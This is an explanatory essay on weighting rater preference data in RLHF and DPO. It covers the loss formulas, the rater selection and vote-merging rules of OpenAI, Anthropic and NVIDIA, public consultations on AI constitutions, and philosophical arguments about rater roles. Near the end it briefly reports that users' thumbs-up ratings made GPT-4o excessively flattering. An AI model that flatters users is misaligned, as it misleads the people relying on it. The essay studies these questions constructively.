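# How preference data from narrow or unreliable raters should be weighted in AI training

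## How rater judgments become training data, and where weights enter

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but its answers may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, so developers train it further. In one of the most influential methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and say which is better. These raters may be paid contractors, survey participants or ordinary users.

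Some raters click through without reading, some would answer differently on another day, and some answer carefully but come from a small range of countries, ages or moral traditions. A developer who trains on their judgments decides, deliberately or by default, how much each one should count. The choice is hardest for moral judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful, because there is often no agreed way to check which rater was right.

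### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described one interface for collecting rater judgments in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers typed a message to the model and chose between two replies. They picked the more helpful and honest reply for one dataset, and the more harmful reply for another in which they tried to provoke bad behaviour. They could also mark how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and ignored the strength of the rest, so mild and strong preferences entered the data in the same form, as a prompt, two replies and a label showing which reply the worker chose.

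That record is a preference pair. It doesn't include the rater's reasons, and it may not identify her. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to analysis do not reliably include rater identifiers. Without an identifier, nobody can later weight the label by who gave it.

Developers next use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

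P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%, the conversion that appears in *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answered questions by browsing the web. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. The formula gives each answer a single score that applies to all raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that this implicitly assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. The formula therefore treats disagreement between two raters as random variation.

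Training searches for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. With a weight w on every label, the quantity to minimise, or loss, is

L = −Σ wᵢ · log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

Here xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ⁺ is the answer the rater chose and yᵢ⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The standard version sets every w to 1 and takes the average. If ten raters judge one pair and seven choose A, equal weights give a best-fitting score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing A. Doubling the weight of the other three raters lowers A's weighted share to 7 out of 13, about 54%, and the best-fitting difference to 0.15.

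In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. The weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in scores matters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a case where a slant among raters moves the preference on a pair of answers from 50% to 53%, which raises the score difference by about 0.12. At the mathematical optimum, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/β), so the odds more than triple if β is 0.1. Real training only approximates that optimum, but a slight slant in the labels can still become a much larger one in the output.

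Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets by without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best possible model under the penalty and rearranged it, so that an answer's score equals β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that its frozen starting copy assigns. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. With weights added, the loss becomes

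L = −Σ wᵢ · log σ( β·log[π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)] − β·log[π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)] ).

Both losses give labels unequal influence even when every w is 1. A label's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the current scores give to the opposite choice. That influence is 0.27 if the chosen answer already scores one point higher than the other, and 0.73 if it scores one point lower. Rafailov and colleagues found this feature useful, since a version of their method without it could make the model degenerate. But when raters are careless, it gives a mistaken label on an easy pair more influence than the correct labels around it, because the mistaken label contradicts the scores.

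### Equal weights are still weights

In a dataset of 10,000 labels, one rater might supply 3,000 and seventy others 100 each. If the developer leaves every weight w at 1, the first rater has 30% of the total weight and each of the others has 1%, so raters who work faster or longer have more influence on the model. The developer could instead multiply the weight of each of the first rater's labels by 1/30, so that all 71 people have the same total weight, about 1.4% each. This loses information, because the 3,000 labels then count only as much as 100. If the labels are independent, the effective sample size by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights) drops from 10,000 to about 7,200.

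A rater's effect on the result also depends on how often she disagrees with the others. If the prolific rater always sides with the other seventy, her 30% of the weight changes nothing, but if she regularly differs from them on moral questions, it may decide many of the close ones.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats all comparisons as "binary and of equal weight", yet when Anthropic vetted its crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data.

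### Five places where weights enter

Recruitment comes first and is the hardest step to undo. Anyone the developer never hires, or later removes, has a weight of zero, and reweighting cannot recover judgments that were never collected. A qualification test is therefore also a weighting rule. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes a screening test for the roughly 40 contractors whose judgments went into training.

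The number of labels each rater supplies depends on seemingly administrative choices, such as how a platform pays raters and assigns tasks. Paying per task presumably gives quick workers more influence over the training data as well as more money, unless the developer caps the number of labels per person.

When several raters judge the same item, the developer has to decide whether to merge their votes. If six raters prefer A and four prefer B, ten separate labels lead to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A majority vote turns them into one label for A, the same label a unanimous vote would produce, so the four dissenters get no weight on that item. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems merge votes this way before fitting the reward model. The developer also has to decide whether to keep ties. *WebGPT*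 kept them as labels of 50%, which pull the two scores together, whereas Anthropic left them out.

Weights enter most visibly as multipliers in the loss. They can vary by rater, group or individual label, and they don't have to reflect trust. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the longer ranking would have had six times the influence if every pair counted equally. The loss divides by the number of pairs in each ranking, which gives the two rankings equal weight.

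The word "weight" can mislead here because some methods use it for something other than a plain multiplier on a label's influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) puts a reliability w inside the probability of the label. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the rater's label, the probability of seeing that label is w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p). When w is 1, this gives ordinary DPO. When w is 1/2, the label carries no information, and when w is 0, training reverses the label. A plain multiplier would instead halve the label's influence at 1/2 and remove it at 0. Estimating reliability is a separate statistical problem.

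The last place weights enter is the mix of reward signals. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and balanced the two during training with an adjustable coefficient. If the coefficient on harmlessness is close to zero, how well the developer weighted the raters who judged harm has little effect. Separating the questions also made raters agree more often, on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict.

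Developers now train models on other signals as well as human ratings. In AI feedback, a capable language model replaces the human rater and picks the better answer, often by reference to written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the influential early example, used human labels for helpfulness and an AI judge for harmlessness. In a 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues find that AI labels can match human ones on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at far lower cost, and that many systems still keep some human supervision as a reference point. For mathematics and code, developers can use rewards based on automatic checks of the answers. These rewards do not capture safety, tone or general helpfulness, and Liu and colleagues describe them as a complement to human feedback. Their survey covers published research, so it does not show what share of the training signal for any company's current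 model comes from people.

Written principles do not remove the weighting question either. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by aggregating preferences about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

### Unreliable raters and narrow pools

An unreliable rater gives answers that do not reflect a stable judgment or do not reflect the standard the developer asked about, perhaps because the rater is tired, rushed or confused by the instructions. A pool of raters is narrow when its members share a small range of backgrounds or views, even if each member answers sincerely and consistently. Giving an unreliable rater less weight makes sense, but reducing everyone's weight equally in a narrow pool achieves nothing because the proportions stay the same. To correct for narrowness, the developer has to find other people or give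 more weight to the few outsiders already in the pool.

The two problems also respond differently to more data. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the statistics for the simple case, in which m raters are drawn independently from a population where a share p prefers A. The share of A labels is then an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/m. If p is 70%, the typical error is about 14 percentage points with 10 raters and 1.4 points with 1,000. But the estimate is only for the population the raters came from. A thousand raters from one city give a precise estimate of opinion in that city, but adding more of them doesn't reduce the difference between opinion there and elsewhere.

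Collecting more labels does not entirely remove the effect of random error. If a fifth of the labels are coin tosses, a true preference of 80% shows up as 74%. The more popular answer still comes out ahead, so on a single pair the main harm is a score difference that is too small.

A shared slant is worse because collecting more labels does not reduce it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose choices all shift by an amount δ, which moves the average by f·δ. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average moves by 3 points, whether there are a thousand labels or a million. Correlation between raters also makes a sample less informative than the same number of independent raters would be. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, the effective sample size is about 48. These numbers are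 illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. The slant in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model comes from stressful working conditions, which shows that unreliable raters can err in the same direction. A shared slant therefore does not prove shared values, though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

In simulations, too, consistent over- or under-rating did more harm than random noise. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), models that learned to combine the scores of several AI judges still explained over half the variation in ratings when 30% of the training ratings contained random noise. With 50% contamination from consistent over- or under-rating, they explained less than 40%. Because the contamination levels differ, these numbers do not measure how much more harm consistent errors do.

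Moral labels make it hard to tell unreliable raters from a narrow pool. A user might ask for help keeping a terminal diagnosis from his father, as the family has agreed to do. Answer A helps him work out what to say, while answer B declines and urges him to tell his father the truth. Of ten raters, eight label A more harmful and two label B more harmful. The two would have given the same label whether they misread the question or believed that pressing a family to abandon its decision is the greater wrong, a view that might be the majority's in a different pool.

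Statistical methods usually assume a latent true preference, a single correct label behind the observed ones. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that annotators over 30 rated 2.5% more comments as toxic than younger annotators did, and it treats such gaps as bias to correct in estimating the true label. The gap alone doesn't show which age group is closer to the truth, or whether a single true label exists. Even if one does, a single observed label reveals little. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test for a reversal errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true score difference. The error rate is 27% at a difference of 1 and approaches 50% for closely contested pairs, where the difference is near zero.

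Asking further questions would help more than collecting more votes of the same kind. The developer could show the two dissenters the pair again a week later, ask for their reasons, or show the pair to raters from elsewhere. If the dissenters gave the same answers again, carelessness would be less likely, although someone who misunderstood the instructions might also repeat her answer. A cheaper but riskier option is to make the pair a gold question, an item whose answer the developer fixes in advance to test raters. If the fixed answer is A, both dissenters fail. If they are then removed from the pool even though their answers were sincere, the reliability check will have made the pool narrower.

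## What developers' documents say about selecting and weighting raters

OpenAI used a test of this kind to choose the contractors who trained InstructGPT. Anthropic decided against using one for a similar assistant it was building the same year. Both companies published their reasons and some of their numbers. Papers like these are good evidence of what a team intended, but weaker evidence of how individual labels were made. Neither company reports trying a different selection rule on the same task, so the papers can't show that the rules they describe worked.

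### Two policies from 2022

OpenAI assessed candidate raters on four criteria, which it lists in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several model answers by quality, and OpenAI measured how often their flags and rankings matched those of its researchers. Candidates also replied to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the replies, but it treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively.

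OpenAI used the fourth question to try to assemble a team that collectively covered many groups. It explained that it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what they could recognise.

A cut-off of 75% is demanding for judgments like these. In earlier work on summarisation, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some researchers might well have missed the cut-off themselves, though the tasks differ.

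An agreement score also can't show whether a candidate was careless or held a different view. Suppose that 60 of 100 test items are clear and 40 are contested. A careful candidate might match the researchers on all the clear items but only 12 contested ones, while a careless candidate might match them on 52 clear items and, by guessing, on 20 contested ones. Both would score 72%, which is below the cut-off.

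OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, or about four people, and Americans 17%. Three quarters were under 35. Judging from these 19 replies, the group was fairly mixed by nationality.

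The company also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used this group only to evaluate models. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, a gap larger than the reported margins of error. This suggests that inter-rater agreement is a poor measure of whatever the test selected for. It doesn't prove that the screening failed, because raters chosen for their alertness to sensitive content may notice more to disagree about.

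In another check, OpenAI split its training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had not merely memorised individual tastes. All five groups had passed the same screening test, though, so the result does not show how well the models would predict the preferences of people the test had excluded.

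Few of these judgments concerned moral questions. Among the classified prompts used to train the reward model, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment and 6.9% contained sensitive content, so average agreement across the whole dataset is weak evidence of agreement on moral questions. OpenAI's instructions also settled one such question in advance by requiring raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, even if they disagreed. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations. It acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences as well as its raters', since the researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases in a shared chat room.

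In the same paper, OpenAI made an early proposal for unequal weights, suggesting that a developer might want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text disproportionately affects that group. This would have been difficult with OpenAI's own data, because its demographic survey was anonymous and, to save money, it had collected only one contractor label for most comparisons.

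*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Anthropic started from a different guess, which was that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. Staff therefore spot-checked the workers' writing and left their choices between answers alone, apart from banning a small number of people whose data was very poor. They also let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

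A core group of about 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group, 115 of whom answered a demographic survey, mostly worked on provoking bad behaviour. The people who judged harm were therefore a somewhat different mix from those who judged helpfulness, and probably less closely vetted.

Even light checks narrowed the pool of raters. Anthropic tried workers from outside the United States and decided against them because spot checks suggested that their data was worse, although it did not study this systematically. Someone with weak English but sound moral judgment could easily do badly in spot checks of English conversation. None of the 28 select workers who answered the survey was 55 or older, compared with 18 of the other 115 respondents. However, about half of the select group came from Upwork, so the hiring platform may explain the age gap better than the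 writing checks do.

How workers were paid affected their influence more than any of these checks did. The select workers came in roughly equal numbers from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and its workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. An average Mechanical Turk worker therefore had about four to six times the influence of an average Upwork worker, although Anthropic had not decided that Mechanical Turk workers had better judgment.

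When Anthropic later compared labels on about 320 examples, its researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The company called this agreement poor but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. OpenAI's 72.6% is not directly comparable because it measures agreement among contractors on different material.

Anthropic found that the usual quality controls suited open-ended conversation poorly. It tried having workers review one another's conversations, but workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. Weighting workers by agreement would have reduced the influence of those who asked the hardest questions, which a developer needs to get good moral data.

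### NVIDIA's rule for merging votes

NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes preference data under the name HelpSteer. Its researchers argue for strict filtering partly by comparing their data with datasets like Anthropic's. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models built on the open model Llama 3 did not exceed 60% on a hard test of chat answers after training on Anthropic's dataset, but exceeded 80% after training on NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 data. The datasets differed in more than their raters, however. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low quality of the older data both to the weak models that wrote the answers and to limited checks on the raters.

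For the 2024 dataset, NVIDIA asked Scale AI to have three to five people judge each pair of answers independently. They chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Zero was not an option, because the researchers wanted to discourage fence-sitting. The researchers then processed each item in three steps:

1. They kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the rest.
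2. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, they discarded the item.
3. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the result was 0, they left the item out of training.

Suppose five people judge the two answers to the man who wants to keep a terminal diagnosis from his father. Answer A helps him, and answer B urges him to tell the truth. Four prefer B and vote 2, 2, 2 and 1. The fifth thinks A is much better and votes −3. The three closest votes are 2, 2 and 2, so the item goes into training as a preference for B of strength 2. The result would have been the same if the dissenter had agreed with everyone else. The average of all five votes is 0.8, which rounds to 1.

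| Votes (positive numbers favour B) | Votes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 1, −3 | 2, 2, 2 | B preferred, strength 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | B preferred, strength 2 |
| 2, 2, −3 | all three | discarded, since the votes differ by 5 |
| 1, 1, −1 | all three | average rounds to 0, left out of training |

As the second row of the table shows, two dissenters out of five can have no effect, just like one. With only three votes, a lone dissenter always keeps the item out of training, because two votes on opposite sides can be within 2 points of each other only if they are 1 and −1, and then the average rounds to 0. A dissenter can therefore block an item that three people judged but usually has no effect on one that five people judged. Her influence depends on how many colleagues happened to receive the same item, which is unrelated to her reliability.

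Dropping her vote can also give the majority's answer more weight. Wang and colleagues tested a loss that multiplies each label by its strength, so a preference of strength 2 counts twice as much as one of strength 1. In the first row of the table, removing the dissenter doubles the multiplier on the majority's answer. The weighted loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss with the same training. RewardBench checks whether a model picks the answers that the test's creators marked as better, so this small gain doesn't show that stronger moral preferences deserve extra weight.

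The second filtering step discarded 10% of the tasks and the third removed 22% of what remained, or about 30% in all, which left 7,118 preference pairs. Agreement, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and this form penalises large disagreements most. The researchers concluded that removing outlying votes is an effective way to improve agreement. But removing such votes will almost always raise agreement among the rest, whether the removed votes were mistakes or sincere minority views.

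For the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues kept this rule and widened the pool to more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. They required relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. The dataset has 40,476 items with three to five votes each, so the average person supplied about 20 to 30 votes, and no small group need dominate. But each item still has at most five votes, and the rule keeps only the closest three. If one rater in five comes from a tradition that sees an item differently, the rule will usually discard her vote, so recruiting more widely doesn't ensure that her view counts.

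The researchers write that a large spread in ratings suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, and their filter excludes the item in either case. This policy is reasonable for code, but for moral questions it removes the items on which people's values differ most. Few such items may have reached the raters, however, because NVIDIA had already filtered out harmful and illegal content.

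The 2025 paper describes removing any item that even one rater marked as having two invalid answers. This gives a single rater more influence than they have when choosing between the answers, where strongly preferring the unpopular one tends to have no effect.

Scores in the 2025 data also differed by vendor. Scale AI supplied the raters for general questions, science and code, and their merged scores clustered around 2 and −2. Another company, Translated, supplied the raters for other languages, and their scores clustered around 0. The researchers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though easier questions could also explain the difference. If a developer multiplied each label by its strength, Scale AI's raters would count for more on average.

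### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to consult a public directly, whereas InstructGPT's contractors and NVIDIA's specialists were not meant to represent anyone. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt. Participants proposed and voted on the written principles, or constitution, that would guide AI feedback, instead of comparing answers.

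A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, by asking whether people had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They judged that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and people who don't follow technology news may well have different views about how AI should behave.

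Participants voted on Polis, a website where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that a constitution could not bring about, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

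To combine the votes, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups according to how they voted, which here produced two. The score for a statement s is the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s).

The cut-off was 0.723, which is roughly 85% agreement in both groups. The paper gives the group sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than 1,002 people, but the proportions are enough to show how the score works. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one has about 83% support overall but scores only 0.57, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. Because the groups count equally, one extra supporter in the smaller group raises the score about 1.8 times as much as one in the larger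 group, if support is otherwise equal and everyone votes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This description overlooks the protection the score gives the smaller group, but it fits any minority too small to form its own group. For example, if 55 people, 5% of the total, all fall in the larger group and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.92.

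The researchers chose the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, merging similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. They considered keeping every statement and using each one in training in proportion to its score, but did not adopt this approach, so a statement just below the cut-off had no influence.

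Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. The experiment compares two lists of principles, so it can't show whether the voting rule or the choice of participants caused these differences. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

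OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had earlier described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and rules under consideration. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI compared their views with the Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and adopted some changes where they did not. A secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80% agreement, participants from more than 50 countries and a change to the rules on political content.

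If those figures are right, the average country had about 20 participants. On a question that divides a country evenly, a random sample of 20 has a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The survey may therefore detect a broad international pattern, but it gives little information about any one country. Readers also can't tell from the 80% figure whether the remaining disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from particular groups.

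OpenAI also kept the final decision on any changes that participants prompted. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, the company turned disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Anthropic's researchers had discretion too, mostly in moderating and merging statements, but the vote scores determined which statements entered the constitution.

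In a follow-up that reused the survey's prompts, OpenAI asked people to rank answers and then to rate six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Participants could also write their own criteria, which no other participant saw or rated. A scale like this records how much people care, but it also creates another way for some people to gain influence by accident. If a developer simply averaged the ratings, someone who habitually answers 10 would affect the result five times as much as someone with the same view who habitually answers 2.

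### What remains undisclosed

Published rules make some of a developer's moral choices visible. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a public reference that outsiders can criticise and a shared framework for training and evaluation inside the company.

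Model specifications and constitutions mainly describe how a model should behave. When two raters apply the same rule and disagree, these documents may not specify whether the developer counts both labels, drops one or asks a third person.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having some of the strongest models available to do the work. Job advertisements show that a company wants human judgments, but they don't show how it combines them.

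Even technical papers often don't explain these choices. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) surveys well-known methods and finds that developers select raters, check their work and combine their judgments in very different ways, with justifications that are often partial, implicit or absent. He argues that the right choices depend on whether raters are extending the developer's judgment, supplying evidence or exercising authority on the public's behalf. Unless developers state the raters' role, an outsider can't tell whether dropping a dissenting vote was sensible. Dropping it may be sensible if the rater's task was to apply company policy, but it is much harder to defend if she was there to represent people who share her views.

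InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant date from 2022, and HelpSteer is an open research dataset, so their rules are weak evidence of how companies weight raters for current commercial models. If a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, gives no rater weights, that doesn't imply the weights were equal. Anthropic's 2022 data was lopsided even though its weights were nominally equal.

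To reconstruct how much weight each rater actually received, an outsider would need to know how many labels each rater gave, how many people were removed and why, how votes were merged, whether the loss used any multipliers and how large they were, and what share of the reward came from human judgments. Developers could easily publish the first two without naming anyone. Even complete records would mainly describe the process as the developer designed it, and a deployed system can depart from that design. OpenAI found this in 2025, when users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o excessively flattering.

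## Philosophical arguments about whose moral judgment should count

Even if a developer published every weight it used, readers might not know whether the weights were right. They can use Coyne's three roles (extension, evidence and authority) to judge the weights, because each role calls for different rules for recruiting raters, testing them and handling dissent.

### Three reasons to listen to a rater

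In the extension role, a rater stands in for a developer that has no time to judge every case. She should answer as she thinks the developer would, even if she disagrees. The developer should recruit people who predict its judgments well, and gold questions are a fair way to find them. Agreement among raters is also a fair test, because they are all trying to predict the same judgments. A dissenting label is probably a mistake, so the developer can give it no weight. If the developer thinks the whole panel got an item wrong, it can overrule them. InstructGPT's screening test mostly suits this role.

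In the evidence role, the developer wants to learn something it doesn't know, which might be a fact such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. It should look for people with relevant knowledge and may leave others out. Agreement is a reasonable but fallible test of whether raters know the answer, since people who know it tend to give the same one. A majority vote can also be sensible. If eleven raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But a dissenter who knows something the others don't may deserve more weight than all of them.

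The developer might instead want evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether its members find a word offensive. Raters then resemble poll respondents. They need no expertise, but as a group they should be representative of the community. Disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, so low agreement is no reason to distrust them. If 30% of the community finds the word offensive, the best label is 30%, and a majority vote would lose that information.

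Raters in the authority role have some right to decide, so their verdict gives the developer a reason to act on it even if the developer thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature. He thinks a lone contractor lacks this authority, but a group may acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by them. Gold questions and agreement with other raters are not fair tests of people who are entitled to disagree. A dissenter keeps her full vote even when she loses. Majority rule is the usual starting point for combining votes, and it is easier to justify to the losers if they have a fair chance of winning on other questions. A minority that loses every time has a better case for extra weight.

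A small change in the instructions can change a rater's role. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" is being asked to extend the developer's judgment, while one asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer is being asked to decide for herself. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whose standard of harm to apply. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain the low agreement between raters that many projects report. If so, some raters who seem to disagree are answering different questions, a problem that changing their weights won't fix.

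### Mixing the roles

Coyne argues that a developer cannot treat the same raters as both its proxies and the public's representatives. Representatives have authority only if their judgment is independent of the developer's. A developer can sensibly manage proxies by selecting raters who agree with it, training them on its worked examples and overruling them when they stray, but each of these practices removes that independence.

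Suppose the public divides 60 to 40 on a moral question and the developer's staff agree with the majority. The developer recruits a random sample and screens it with gold questions on similar topics. If the screening removes a quarter of the people who share the staff's view and three quarters of those who don't, then out of every 100 people recruited, 45 who share the staff's view and 10 who don't will remain. About 82% of the panel now shares the staff's view. Presenting this figure as the public's verdict would shift responsibility for the decision to people who didn't make it, a danger that Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

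The developer writes a panel's questions and chooses how to count the answers, so one might object that no panel is ever independent. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies that bind them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A developer could therefore give raters authority, but only by giving up the final say. OpenAI kept the final say when it consulted the public on its Model Spec, so the participants were more like a source of evidence than a legislature.

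Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, because extension aims to capture the developer's opinion and evidence aims to establish the facts. The exception is a developer whose policy is to follow the facts or the community's standards, since its best proxy is someone who knows them. Evidence and authority combine more easily. In an example Coyne borrows from the political philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

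### Twenty raters from one town

Suppose a developer asks twenty people from one religious town to judge jokes about religion. Sixteen say a joke about a forgetful priest is harmful, and four say it is harmless.

If the raters are the developer's proxies, the right weights depend on its policy. If the policy allows gentle jokes about clergy but forbids jokes that demean believers, the four are correct, and they should get nearly all the weight if they also match the policy on other items. The sixteen should not get extra weight for agreeing with one another. They might still be right about the morality of the joke, in which case the developer should change its policy.

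If the developer wants to know whether the joke hurts religious people, the raters' experience probably makes them better judges than twenty people who have never practised a religion. But the townspeople have attended the same services and talked to one another, so their labels are not twenty independent observations. If any two labels have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 3. The labels are also weak evidence of how the joke affects people of other faiths or people who have left this one. The four dissenters may be believers who don't mind the joke, so the developer should ask them about it before reducing their weight.

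Now suppose the twenty are part of a national poll of 200 people. They make up 10% of the sample, but only 2% of the country lives in communities like theirs, so each of their answers should get a fifth of the weight it would have if all 200 counted equally. If 30% of the other respondents object to the joke, this correction lowers the overall figure from 35% to 31%. The sixteen who object and the four who don't lose weight in the same proportion, because nobody is doubting their judgment. For a poll of the town alone, the estimate would be 80%, with a typical error of 9 percentage points if the developer chose the twenty at random.

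A town library might install an assistant whose developer has promised to let twenty randomly chosen residents set the limits on its humour, with one vote each. If they reject a joke by sixteen votes to four, it is excluded even if the developer considers it harmless, and the four keep an equal vote on the next joke. The same panel would have no authority over an assistant that people use worldwide. If the panel's members had merely answered a job advertisement, they would have no clear claim to decide for the town either.

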